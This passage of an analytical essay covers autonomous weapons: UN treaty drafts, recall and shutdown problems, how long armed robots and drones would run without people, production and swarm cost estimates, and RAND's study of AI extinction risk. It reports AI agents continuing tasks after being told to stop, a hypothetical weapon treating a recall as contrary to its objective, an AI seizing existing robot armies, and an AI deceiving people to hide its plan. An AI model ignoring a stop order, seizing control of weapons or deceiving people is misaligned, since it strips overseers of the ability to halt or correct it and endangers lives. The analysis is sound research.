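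Governments have discussed similar limits for all countries. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the United Nations experts' report of 2023 said that states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations. The draft of December 2025 by the GGE on LAWS went into more detail. It would prohibit the use of an autonomous weapon whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. Turchin's program would plainly fail that test. The draft also lists measures that states "should" take:

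- limit how long a weapon operates, where, against what, and how many attacks it can make by itself
- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention
- make sure that people can deactivate it in time "and/or" that it has a way to destroy or disable itself
- keep it within a defined perimeter

Because of the words "and/or", a weapon with an off switch but no timer would satisfy the third measure. Once everyone who could use the switch was dead, the weapon would have no other shutoff. To cover fighting that continues after the soldiers are dead, the draft would need to require the self-acting mechanism as well.

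The December draft is not the final agreement either. During the last session, the chair removed a paragraph under which states would have refrained from making or stockpiling autonomous weapons that could not be used lawfully. In an automatic transcript published as the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained that some delegations rejected the binding word "shall", while a weaker word might dilute existing duties. He left the matter for future negotiations. Without that paragraph, the text puts less pressure on states to avoid stockpiling a weapon with no working end condition, which a hacker or a mistaken order could later activate.

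The document that states adopted in September 2026 does not bind anyone. Austria's delegate complained of important deletions and last-minute changes, according to the machine transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. In Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, the director of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots says that states substantially diluted the text in the last hours of the talks. Türkiye accepted the document on the understanding that it does not require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use, and that a weapon may act by itself within limits a person has authorised beforehand (United Nations transcript of the final day). On that reading, a machine could lawfully keep operating after its commander's death, and what it could do would depend on how narrow the authorised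 limits were.

Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that about 100 countries at the review conference in November wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. Some delegations rejected the word "negotiate" in the mandate, so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts may still recommend a binding protocol. In a UN General Assembly committee in October, 163 states had called for negotiations, as the Red Cross points out in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). But the convention works by consensus, so any member can block an agreement.

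The existing law of war still applies in the meantime, and one of its oldest rules, included in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, forbids ordering that there shall be no survivors. Turchin's program, "Find a human, kill the human, repeat", is such an order. A lawful order against enemy soldiers has to spare those who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. The rule therefore excludes the most extreme kind of open-ended order, but it does not set a date on which a weapon must switch itself off.

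### Machines that carried on without an operator

Several aircraft have kept flying after people lost control of them. On 4 July 1989, a Soviet pilot ejected from his MiG-23 fighter over Poland because he believed the engine was failing. The engine recovered, and the autopilot kept the plane flying west for about 900 kilometres, across East Germany, West Germany and the Netherlands into Belgium. American fighters followed it without shooting it down. The MiG ran out of fuel and crashed into a house near Kortrijk, killing a young man.

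Early in 2017, US Army operators in Arizona lost contact with a Shadow, an unarmed surveillance drone. It turned up days later in a tree in Colorado, about 1,000 kilometres away, presumably having flown until it ran out of fuel. The Shadow normally stays within about 125 kilometres of its control station, so it evidently carried enough fuel to fly far beyond the range of its radio link.

Designers program uncrewed vehicles with lost-link behaviour, the actions a vehicle takes when it loses contact with its operator. A drone may circle, return to base or fly to a chosen point and land. These instructions can fail. In August 2010 a US Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost its link and failed to turn back as programmed. It entered restricted airspace near Washington before its operators regained control.

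In September 2009, the US Air Force lost control of a Reaper, a drone that can carry missiles and bombs, as it flew towards Afghanistan's northern border. An American fighter shot it down before it could cross.

None of these aircraft chose a target after losing its operator, so they show only that a machine can keep moving. People stopped the Reaper and recovered the Fire Scout. The MiG and apparently the Shadow came down because they ran out of fuel. In a world without people, all of them would have run out of fuel or collided with something within hours.

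### Who could call a halt

Losing contact is a technical problem while the commander is alive. After the commander dies, someone else must also have the right to give the order and be able to prove it.

At the end of the Second World War in Europe, Germany's new leader called off submarine attacks, but at least one crew kept fighting. Hitler killed himself on 30 April 1945, having named Admiral Karl Dönitz as his successor. On 4 May Dönitz ordered German submarines by radio to stop attacking. The next day one of them, U-853, sank an American coal ship off Rhode Island. Nobody knows whether its crew had received the order, because the US Navy sank the submarine within a day and everyone aboard died.

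A recall order works only if the recipient believes it. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese lieutenant, kept fighting on the Philippine island of Lubang until 1974. He had seen leaflets announcing Japan's surrender but thought they were enemy tricks. He gave up only after his former commander travelled to the island and relieved him of duty. A robot with strict checks against forged signals could be just as hard to recall, and once everyone with the right code was dead, nobody could send it an order it would accept.

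Armies could give recall codes to more people, so that someone would probably survive to use them. But each extra holder is another person an enemy could capture or bribe. Codes that can only stop weapons would be safer to share, since an enemy who stole one could disarm the force but not direct it at new victims. An army at war might still think the risk of being disarmed too great.

A machine could also receive a recall and keep operating. In tests, some AI agents have continued a task after being told to stop. Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, describe a hypothetical case in which commanders try to recall an autonomous unit as a crisis eases. The unit's objective is to "defend at all costs", so it interprets the recall as contrary to that objective and keeps operating. They report no test in which a weapon behaved this way. The scenario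 would not apply to a simple drone whose software only matches camera images to a stored list of targets. It becomes more plausible as weapons use AI that interprets orders in ordinary language. The designers of such weapons would have to make obeying a recall part of the objective itself.

The soldiers or civilians under attack might try to end the fighting by surrendering. In *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015), Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, thinks it can be acceptable to use an autonomous weapon that cannot reliably recognise surrender if it strikes soon after launch, because its targets would have had little time to surrender anyway. A missile already in flight cannot reliably recognise surrender either. But the longer a weapon operates between release and attack, the more likely it is that its targets will have surrendered, and the harder its use is to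 defend. By Sparrow's reasoning, a machine still hunting soldiers months after its own army has died would be among the hardest to justify.

The ICRC doubts that autonomous weapons could be aimed at people in realistic combat without seriously endangering wounded or surrendering soldiers. When Russian soldiers reportedly surrendered to Ukrainian drones and ground robots in April 2026, people were controlling at least some of the machines and could see what was happening. Without those operators, someone would have had to program the machines in advance to recognise raised hands or a white flag and hold their fire.

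A government can surrender only if somebody is left to accept. Survivors could announce by radio that their country had given up, but if the winning government no longer existed, nobody could order its machines to stop. It might still help if the survivors recalled their own robots. Enemy robots with orders to destroy only military machines would find and destroy the recalled ones, then run out of targets. Recalling the robots would achieve nothing if the enemy robots also had orders to kill people.

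Nuclear strategists faced a similar problem during the Cold War. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Thomas Schelling wrote that the two governments would have to bargain over the end of a nuclear war while still fighting it. Each government would still have to be able to communicate and control its forces. According to Desmond Ball's *Targeting for Strategic Deterrence* (1983), American planners in the early 1960s provided for sparing the Soviet command system at first. If an American attack killed everyone in Moscow who could order a halt, the surviving Soviet missile crews might keep firing.

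Other strategists thought this gave up the most effective threat. In *Victory Is Possible*, Colin Gray and Keith Payne (1980) wanted American plans to target the Soviet leadership and its means of control, because Soviet leaders would fear losing their regime above all. Threatening to kill the leaders may help prevent a war, but killing them removes the people most able to end one.

Large autonomous forces would strengthen the case for sparing leaders. A missile crew or submarine captain can still decide to stop after losing their government, but a robot without an end condition cannot. An attacker who expected to face such robots would have reason to spare the enemy's leaders and leave their recall codes and transmitters intact. If the robots could not receive a recall, sparing the leaders would gain nothing, and the attacker would have to destroy the robots or wait for them to run down.

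## How long armed machines would run without people

If nobody can recall a robot army, survivors have to wait for it to run down. The wait depends mostly on whether the machines move. Nearly all the armed robots and drones now fighting in Ukraine would stop within hours or days of losing the people who steer, charge, load and repair them. A machine that lies still until a target appears could stay dangerous for months or perhaps years, and mines stay dangerous for decades. Robot armies could fight each other for years only if factories made new weapons without workers, and no country's arms industry can do this.

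### Energy and ammunition

The Ukrainian gun robot that held a position for 45 days had to leave it regularly for servicing by a crew four kilometres behind the front, TechRadar's *Not 300 but almost* reports. Each service took about four hours at first and two after the unit bought more batteries, according to an interview with the commander relayed by Charter 97 (2026). The robot had about 22 services over the 45 days, or roughly one every two days, so it would probably have stopped within about two days if the crew had died.

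In Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026), a spokesperson for the robot's army corps says that there is never enough battery charge or ammunition. The main remedies are bigger batteries or two to four batteries per robot. Even if four batteries let the robot run four times as long, it would stop after about eight days. Its ammunition could run out much sooner, because a heavy machine gun firing continuously at around 500 rounds a minute uses a thousand rounds in about two minutes.

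Small electric drones have even less time. In 2018, Turchin put their battery life at about ten minutes, enough for one or two kilometres. He thought a small combustion engine could extend the range to about 1,000 kilometres, but at 100 kilometres an hour that is only ten hours of flying. Battery-powered attack drones in Ukraine now reach targets up to about ten kilometres away, and the batteries often die in mid-flight, according to *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025). Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, spent six months on a Ukrainian team that flew first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through a camera.

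A robot could in principle plug itself into a charger, but the charger would need a working electricity supply. No one has tested how long a national grid would run unattended, so any figure is an inference. Automatic controls balance supply and demand from second to second, and people handle the problems those controls cannot. On 28 April 2025 the grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed within seconds while operators were on duty, and engineers worked into the next morning to restore them. A grid that failed this way would stay down if there were no engineers to restart it.

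Fuel would run short too. Coal-fired power stations need deliveries, gas-fired ones need pipeline pressure, and nuclear reactors usually shut down automatically when they lose their connection to the grid. A large grid would probably fail within days, but a dam or solar farm that supplied only a few nearby chargers might keep working for much longer.

### Breakdowns and losses

Many drones do not work even when people look after them. Jajcay found that about a quarter of his team's drones had a fault that kept them from taking off, most often in the radio receiver or the video transmitter. The team fixed some with a software update and stripped many others for parts. Of the sorties it flew, 43 percent hit the intended target and enemy jamming brought down 31 percent. In about 10 percent, the drone hit its target but the warhead did not explode. These figures come from one team in one sector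 in 2024 and 2025, and Jajcay expects reliability to improve as manufacturing does.

Some of these problems would disappear once the people were gone. A fully autonomous drone can operate without a radio receiver, and a jammer stops when its power runs out. Bad batteries and dud warheads would remain, and nobody would be there to find them before launch.

Ground robots need more repair than drones because mud, rough ground and mine blasts wear out their tracks and motors. Modern War Institute's *Networked for War* describes how Ukrainian brigades put workshops of 10 to 12 people inside their drone battalions to diagnose faults, make spare parts and change radio frequencies when the Russians change their jamming. It warns that without repair near the front, robots become single-use weapons and units quickly use up their stocks. Some armies are testing mobile workshops with a 3D printer and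 welding equipment, but each carries only two technicians and needs resupply after two days. Euromaidan Press' *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook* reports that Ukraine also has to cope with shortages of spare parts and dozens of robot models.

Enemy fire destroys many more machines. One Ukrainian brigade reported losing two to five ground robots a day in late 2025, according to Bidochko's *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (2026). Ukraine lost six robots trying to rescue a soldier who was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days; a seventh brought him back. A Ukrainian officer quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* says that in some conditions the robots fail to reach their destination four times out of five. Russian interceptor drones have cut the working life of a reconnaissance drone from hundreds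 of flying hours to as little as one sortie, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Fixed-wing drone for the cost of a Daewoo Lanos* (2026).

These loss rates would not apply directly to a war without people, because people direct most of the attacks. If the operators on both sides died, remotely controlled interceptors would stop flying, and a surviving autonomous robot might be safer from the enemy than it is today.

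Both sides would also stop improving their defences. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* reports that Ukraine's forces told researchers the share of their guided rockets that hit fell from nearly 70 percent in 2022 to around 30 percent in 2023–24, and often to about 8 percent in 2025. Russian crews had learned to shoot them down. If nobody updated the weapons' software, their hit rate would stay much the same.

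### Navigation and communications

Losing their operators would stop far more machines than running out of power would. Bidochko cites an estimate by the head of the company Ark Robotics that no more than 1 percent of the systems used in combat are truly autonomous. Most machines that people call autonomous follow a set route or avoid simple obstacles, and an operator makes the important decisions. If the estimate is right, an army with 100,000 combat systems would have at most 1,000 that could keep choosing targets after every operator had died. The estimate is one executive's guess, and the share is likely to grow because developers are working on robots that can continue or return when they lose contact.

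The communications equipment also needs people. Ukrainian units switch between radio, fibre-optic cable, aerial relays and the Starlink satellite network, depending on the distance, the terrain and the jamming. Bidochko describes robots stranded in a crater or on an open road after their video link broke. Starlink's satellites could stay in orbit for some time, but the ground stations that connect them to the internet need electricity.

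Satellite navigation would last longer. GPS satellites broadcast their positions and the time, and staff on the ground normally send them corrections at least once a day. The US military designed the satellites to keep transmitting for months without these corrections, but with growing errors. For an older generation of satellites, the expected error grew from metres to hundreds of metres in about two weeks, and to kilometres in about six months. Newer satellites have better clocks, so their errors should grow more slowly. A drone could still use the less accurate signal to find a city, but it might stray outside a small area that its software was meant to keep it in.

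Losing GPS would make no difference to many weapons now in use. The FPV drones Jajcay flew had no satellite receiver, compass or other navigation aid, because the pilot steered by sight with help from a navigator. The Zaporizhzhia drones did not need satellites because they carried stored images of the terrain, but those images would match the ground less well after a heavy snowfall or a few years of plant growth.

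### How quickly a force would shrink

This simple calculation only illustrates how these losses add up. If a force starts with *N* machines and a share *s* of those remaining survives each day, *N* × *s*ᵗ are left after *t* days. A force of 100,000 that loses a tenth of its machines every day (*s* = 0.9) has fewer than one left after about 109 days. If it loses one in a hundred (*s* = 0.99), this takes about 1,146 days, a little over three years.

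| Share lost each day | Days until half are gone | Days until fewer than one is left, from 100,000 | Days until fewer than one is left, from 1,000,000 | Size the force settles at with 100 new machines a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 109 | 131 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 69 | 1,146 | 1,375 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 11,507 | 13,809 | 100,000 |

Starting with ten times as many machines adds little time. At a daily loss of 10 percent, a million machines last only 22 days longer than 100,000, because the larger force also loses ten times as many each day.

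Production has a much greater effect. If factories add *k* machines a day, the force grows or shrinks to *k*/(1 − *s*) machines, the size at which daily losses equal daily deliveries. With 100 new machines a day and a daily loss of 10 percent, the force settles at 1,000, whether it started with a million or with none, and stays there as long as deliveries continue.

Ukraine's industry delivered 15,000 ground robots in 2025, up from 2,000 the year before, according to Ukrainian figures cited by the Modern War Institute. That is about 41 a day, enough to maintain a force of about 4,100 if it lost 1 percent of its robots each day, or about 410 if it lost 10 percent.

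The calculation fits FPV drones less neatly because each one attacks only once, but production matters at least as much. Ukraine's unmanned forces used 37,054 of them in January 2026, or about 1,200 a day, according to Euromaidan Press. At that rate, a stock of 100,000 would last 84 days. Ukraine can keep this up because more than 500 companies made 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025, according to the Australian Army Research Centre. An article in Small Wars Journal claims that every NATO country, except possibly the United States, would run out of drones within two to three weeks in a war like Ukraine's. Nobody has tested this, but the same reasoning applies, since those countries own few drones and the ones they have are expensive.

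The calculation leaves out several things that could change the result:

- It gives every machine the same chance of surviving each day. In reality, robots charged on the same morning would go flat at about the same time, so a battery-powered force might collapse within days. A few well-hidden machines could last much longer than the average.
- It treats failures as independent of one another, although a storm or a shared software fault could disable thousands of machines at once.
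- It assumes that new machines arrive at a steady rate and work on arrival. If a quarter of them were faulty, as in Jajcay's team, the force would settle at a quarter below the size in the table.
- It keeps the loss rate constant, whereas in a battle the rate depends on how many enemies are left.

### When robot armies fight each other

Lanchester's square law accounts for the changing loss rate. In the earlier example, an army of 1,000 robots destroyed an equally effective army of 800 and had 600 left. The law also gives the battle's length. If each robot destroys one enemy robot every ten days on average, the smaller army is gone after about 11 days. If each destroys one a day, the battle takes little more than a day.

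Factories can prolong the fighting. Suppose that each robot still destroys one enemy every ten days, but each army now receives 50 new robots a day. The larger army still wins, but it takes about 17 days and ends with about 1,140 robots. The losing side's factory keeps sending out 50 robots a day, and the much larger force destroys them soon after they arrive. Some fighting continues every day until the winners destroy the factory or it runs out of parts.

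The smaller army could win if it alone had a factory. With 25 new robots a day, it would destroy the army of 1,000 in about 25 days, despite starting with 200 fewer robots.

Real robots would spend much of their time searching, so a battle could last longer than these figures suggest. It could also end earlier if their batteries ran out while both armies were still largely intact. Either way, two armies without factories would not fight for long.

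### The weapons that already outlast wars

Mines remain dangerous long after the soldiers who laid them have gone. The Landmine Monitor, compiled by the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, recorded 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and other leftover explosives in 2025, the most since 2020. The Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that about 84 percent were civilians. At least 1,955 died, according to The Insider's *Число жертв мин достигло максимума в мире за пять лет* (2026). Records kept since 1999 list more than 165,000 casualties through the end of 2024, according to Common Dreams' coverage of the Monitor's previous edition.

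The worldwide casualty total includes people hurt by recently laid mines, so it does not show how long mines last. Myanmar, where both sides in a civil war are still laying them, had the most casualties. Syria is a better guide. Mine casualties there rose by more than half, to 1,602 in 2025, because civilians returned to areas that were already mined after the Assad government fell at the end of 2024. A Monitor co-author calls Syria a "post-war crisis" for this reason.

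A mine lasts because little in it can run down. The explosive stores its energy chemically and can keep for decades in a sealed casing. Unlike a drone, a mine doesn't use energy to search for a target. Many types have no battery, and the victim's weight supplies the force that sets them off. Improvised mines, which caused more casualties in 2025 than any other type of device, also work by pressure or a tripwire, according to Arab News' *Children made up half of civilian mine casualties in 2025, report says* (2026).

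For the same reason, a minefield cannot carry on a war by itself. Mines do not attack other mines, and each explodes only once. In a country without people, some would kill animals and perhaps damage the occasional robot, but most would sit in the ground until they decayed.

The stock of such weapons is likely to grow. Five European countries near Russia have left the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million mines and Finland plans to start producing a million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Some new mines may have timers or batteries that make them harmless after a while, as self-deactivation rules require for certain types.

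### Machines that wait or recharge

Some drones can lie in wait for a target as a mine does, though not for as long. Jajcay reports that some units in Ukraine land drones beside a road, where they wait several hours for a vehicle to pass. These drones receive commands through a fibre-optic cable, which uses less energy than a radio transmitter, and a pilot still decides when to attack. If the pilot died, the drone would never take off again, but one with autonomous targeting could attack without a pilot.

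A battery that keeps a drone in the air for ten minutes would last about a week if the drone drew a thousandth of the power while waiting, and nearly two years if it drew a hundred-thousandth. Real drones would last less time, because batteries age and lose charge even when idle, and the drone has to keep enough energy for its attack. Water, frost and dirt would also get into motors and cameras, and the drone would be most likely to fail when it tried to move.

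Solar panels can keep a machine supplied with energy, but its parts still wear out. Turchin expects that a small solar-charged drone would rest most of the time, could not cross an ocean and might need several years to cross a continent. He also mentions solar-powered aircraft that stay up for days. One such aircraft, the unarmed Zephyr, later flew for 64 days in 2022 and 67 days in 2025, with people supervising from the ground. It has a wingspan of 25 metres but weighs only about 75 kilograms, so it could carry little weaponry.

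The longest-lived example is Opportunity, a solar-powered Mars rover that NASA designed to work for 90 days. It worked for more than 14 years without repair, until a dust storm in 2018. It covered only about 45 kilometres in that time, and people on Earth planned its route. It was also expensive and carefully tested. A drone built for a few hundred dollars and left out in the rain would not last nearly as long.

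Slow, solar-powered machines could plausibly keep running for years after an army's last flying drone had crashed. If one in a thousand of the remaining machines failed each day, the last of 100,000 would stop after about 31 years. That failure rate is an assumption, because nobody has measured one for armed robots left outdoors without maintenance. The machines would be thinly spread and mostly idle, moving only occasionally, so the danger to human survivors would be more like a minefield than an advancing army.

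### Whether factories could run without people

Assembling a small drone is probably the easiest stage to automate. Jajcay describes many assembly lines in Ukraine that build drones from cheap, ready-made components. A future plant might do the same work with robots alone, as long as components kept arriving. RUSI (2025), a defence research institute in London, reports that Chinese flight controllers, motors and sensors are widespread in Ukraine's drones, and that China has restricted exports of materials such as the germanium used in thermal sensors.

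A stockpile could replace the suppliers for a time. An FPV drone normally has four motors, so a plant that matched Ukraine's 2025 output of 4.5 million drones would use 18 million motors a year. With a two-year stock of motors, chips, batteries and explosives, it could run for up to two years after the last delivery, as long as it had electricity and something could repair it. To continue after that, the machines would have to make the parts themselves.

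The closest research concerns AI in general, not weapons. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has proposed a milestone that she calls self-sufficient AI. Cotra defined it in January 2026 as a population of AI systems, together with the robots and industry that support it, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly dropped dead. Robots would have to maintain the power supply and the buildings, mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and chips, and build new power plants. (A team at the RAND Corporation includes the ability to carry on without human support among the things an AI would need to wipe out humanity, according to Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*.)

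In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 interview for Asterisk magazine, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about robotics and self-driving cars, disagree about when AI will be able to do without people. Cotra thinks this might happen within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens. Both accept that today's industry is nowhere near that point. Cotra guesses that keeping current AI systems running takes the work of tens of millions of people.

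They disagree first about what holds robots back. Cotra suspects that humanoid robots are of little use today mainly because their software is poor, and software is improving quickly. Manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids a year. If output started at 10,000 and doubled every year, it would pass a million a year after seven years.

Lee thinks robots' bodies are also inadequate. People can feel how hard they are gripping something, and engineers have struggled to reproduce this sense in robots. He is even more doubtful that robots will soon be durable. A prototype that runs for an hour or two on a charge and needs repair after a few days cannot replace a person who can work for decades.

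Lee's best evidence is a company whose small wheeled robots were already delivering lunches on a university campus when he wrote about it six years before the interview. The robots seemed ready to spread everywhere, but they still haven't, although the company has grown a lot. He suspects that reliability, repair and thin profit margins held them back, rather than the lack of a technical breakthrough. Ukraine's experience with ground robots is similar. They are useful and cheap, and demand for them is enormous, but people still have to repair them constantly.

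Lee also points to knowledge that nobody has written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip plants. Thousands of workers in Taiwan know how to adjust particular machines when something goes wrong. Cotra replies that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on this sort of work, and that a sufficiently capable AI could read the textbooks and learn the rest by trial and error.

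Another obstacle is the number of small jobs around the world that would still need people. Lee expects specialised machines to do 95 to 99 percent of many jobs and a person to do the rest, such as fixing a conveyor or crawling through a narrow space to connect a cable. If a mine in Chile needs a human for one task in a hundred, somebody has to live near that mine. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do these remaining tasks. She also thinks, in the most speculative part of her forecast, that very capable AI might make the tasks unnecessary, for example by designing tiny machines that reproduce somewhat as living cells do.

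The milestone is in one way too strict for armed machines, because a war does not need an industry that can grow forever. A few years of weapons production from stored chips and motors would be enough to prolong the fighting considerably, and drones that compare camera images with a stored list do not need the huge data centres that run the most advanced AI. Production could also resume if some people survived. Cotra notes that once a few thousand people were enough to support an AI population, a small group of willing or coerced workers could keep it going. An automated arms plant that needed only a few hundred people might likewise keep running after the country's government had collapsed.

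In another way the milestone is too easy, because Cotra imagines a plague that kills everyone but leaves the power stations and factories untouched. A war would damage them, and each side would have good reason to target the other's plants, power lines and mines. The robots would have to rebuild under attack, with parts from an industry spread across several continents. Even if Cotra's forecast is right, an economy that could keep running after such a plague might fail in a war.

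## Whether autonomous weapons could kill everyone

Autonomous weapons could fight on in a world without people only if something killed everyone first. That could be the weapons themselves, or a nuclear war or disease that the machines survived. If neither is plausible, the realistic danger is machines that keep fighting among human survivors.

### What it would cost

Turchin starts from a deliberately crude model. He rounds the world's population up to 10 billion and assigns one drone to each person, because a drone that destroys itself can kill only once. In 2018 the cheapest small drones with a camera cost about $30, so the total would be $300 billion, excluding the cost of delivering the drones and overcoming defences. He considers this too much even for a superpower, which he assumes would spend at most $100 billion on such a weapon, about the cost of the largest military programmes.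 To stay within that limit, each drone could cost no more than $10.

He expected the price to fall even further than that. Manufacturing costs tend to drop by a constant percentage each time output doubles, and the calculator he used gave a sevenfold drop for a thousandfold increase in production, or about 18 percent per doubling. Starting from a bulk price of just under $10, a drone would then cost about $1.30. A government could buy tens of billions of them for roughly $100 billion.

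Defences raise the number of drones needed in Turchin's model by only about a tenth. Turchin assumes that it would take hundreds of drones to kill one person on a warship or in a bunker, but only a few million people could shelter in such places. Killing them would require about a billion extra drones.

Delivery is a bigger problem. A billion 100-gram drones would weigh 100,000 tonnes, which Turchin says only large cargo ships could carry. Ten billion would weigh a million tonnes, and the ships could take them only to the coast.

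### The conditions, and how they look now

Turchin took the usual objections to his scenario and turned each into a condition that would have to hold.

Ukraine's attack drones cost about $500 in 2025, according to *Autonomous Systems Wage War*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. That is 50 times his upper limit of $10.

Russia already launches drones with the necessary range, more than 1,000 kilometres, at Ukrainian cities, but they cost tens of thousands of dollars each.

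The drones would also have to get past defences and outnumber the targets behind them. Turchin argues that good defences can protect only small groups for short periods, and that most people could not stay in a basement for more than a few days. In Ukraine, jamming, nets and interceptors have stopped many drones, but they mostly protect soldiers and important sites. Nobody has tried to protect a whole population from months of drone attacks.

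The political condition is that a cold war, a world war or the collapse of many states gives governments or armed groups a reason to build drones in such numbers. A hack or a mistaken command would then have to turn the drones on civilians. Parts of this condition look more likely than they did in 2018, although no government is known to be building a force that large.

Turchin's last condition is that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arrives at least several years after software good enough to drive a car becomes compact enough to run on a drone. That delay has become harder to count on. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) that his company's models are "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities".

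A drone army would still be dangerous if a more capable AI existed. Turchin himself suggests that an AI only somewhat more capable than people might not have time to develop new weapons and would take over the robots armies already had.

### Aguirre's estimate and the reply to it

Anthony Aguirre is a physicist and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which published the slaughterbots video. Maas and colleagues report his estimate that such drones could cost as little as $100 each. If half of the drones kill someone, each death takes two drones, or $200. Doubling this to pay for delivery gives $400 per death, so an attack that killed 100,000 people would cost $40 million.

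At the same rate, killing all 8.2 billion people would cost about $3.3 trillion, more than the world's military spending in 2024. With $500 drones, it would cost over $16 trillion. Both totals assume that the cost per death would not rise as the killing went on, which is almost certainly wrong.

Maas and colleagues compare Aguirre's figure with the price of nuclear weapons. An American B61 bomb costs an estimated $4.9 million, and a Minuteman III missile with three warheads about $48.5 million. Estimates for a North Korean warhead range from $18 million to $53 million. One of these weapons used on a large city could kill as many people as Aguirre's swarm, so a government that already had them would save little or nothing by buying drones. Maas and colleagues conclude that swarms may be somewhat less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction, "although not dramatically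 so".

Maas and colleagues accept that swarms could be attractive to a government without nuclear weapons, which would otherwise have to pay for a nuclear programme and obtain materials that other countries control. They doubt that terrorists could carry out a swarm attack on a global scale, or prepare one without anyone noticing.

Their main objection in 2023 was that the supply of drones was too small. Janes, a defence information company, had forecast 2,000 attack drones in a decade. The civilian market was much larger, at around five million consumer drones in 2020, and they conceded that attacks causing a million deaths could become possible if all the commercial supply chains switched to weapons.

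### What factories make now

Ukraine produced 4.5 million first-person-view drones in 2025, or more than 12,000 a day. At that rate, it made as many attack drones every four hours as Janes had expected the whole world to buy in ten years. Janes was presumably counting larger and more expensive aircraft, so the comparison exaggerates its error, but the forecast is no longer a useful guide to supply.

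Russian President Vladimir Putin said in April 2025 that his country had made 1.5 million drones of all kinds in the past year and needed many more, according to *Autonomous Systems Wage War*. China does not publish its military output, but it may have the greatest production capacity. Chinese companies make most of the world's consumer drones.

Ukraine and Russia together were therefore making roughly six million drones a year. If Aguirre's figure of two drones per death were right, one year's output would be enough to kill three million people.

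The war itself suggests a much lower rate. Commanders attribute up to 80 percent of casualties to drones. Western estimates put Russian losses in 2025 at roughly 400,000 soldiers killed or wounded, so drones may have caused as many as 320,000 of them. Ukraine made about 14 first-person-view drones for each of those casualties, and more for each death, since many of the wounded survived. The ratio is rough because some of these drones stayed in storage, many attacked vehicles or buildings, and other types of drone caused some of the casualties. Civilians would also be easier to hit than soldiers who expect an attack.

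The table applies both rates to the combined output of six million. It counts every casualty as a death, which overstates how deadly the drones are.

| Deaths | Drones needed at 2 per death | Time to make them | Drones needed at 14 per death | Time to make them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2 million | 4 months | 14 million | 2 years and 4 months |
| 100 million | 200 million | 33 years | 1.4 billion | 233 years |
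| 8.2 billion | 16.4 billion | about 2,700 years | 115 billion | about 19,000 years |

The supply of drones no longer seems to put a million deaths, the threshold Maas and colleagues set for a global catastrophe, out of reach. Their doubts about delivery still apply, since most of these drones fly only about ten kilometres. Most also need a pilot. One Ukrainian executive estimates that only 1 percent of combat systems in general can choose their own targets. If the same were true of these drones, the two countries' annual output would include about 60,000 autonomous ones.

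Current drone production is far too small to cause human extinction, although industry could in principle make small electronic devices on the scale required. Smartphone makers sell about 1.2 billion phones a year. If they could produce drones at that rate, they would need about 14 years to make the necessary 16.4 billion. No government could hide such a project, and other governments would have years to prepare defences or stop it.

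### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

RAND, an American research institute, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, the scientist who proposed the project, wrote in Scientific American that he worked with an engineer and a mathematician. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered, and then tried to disprove it. They examined only whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would want to.

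The team examined nuclear war, disease and deliberate heating of the climate, and reached a different answer for each.

It found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Vermeer writes that even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, they could not hit everybody directly or contaminate all farmland with radiation. The fires would put less ash into the air than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. The war would be a catastrophe, but some people would probably survive and could rebuild the population.

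Disease was harder to judge. Vermeer calls a pandemic a plausible extinction threat, but the report is more cautious. In a passage quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, the team could neither determine whether extinction was likely nor rule it out. The main obstacle to extinction is that some communities would isolate themselves, so an AI would have to find another way to reach them.

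Climate change from carbon dioxide would not kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles. Deliberately releasing much more powerful greenhouse gases on an industrial scale could make the whole planet uninhabitable. RAND considered this a true extinction threat and possibly a counterexample to its hypothesis, but it was unclear what AI would contribute.

From these cases the team derived four requirements, all of which an AI would need to meet:

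- the objective of causing human extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and do not notice its plan in time

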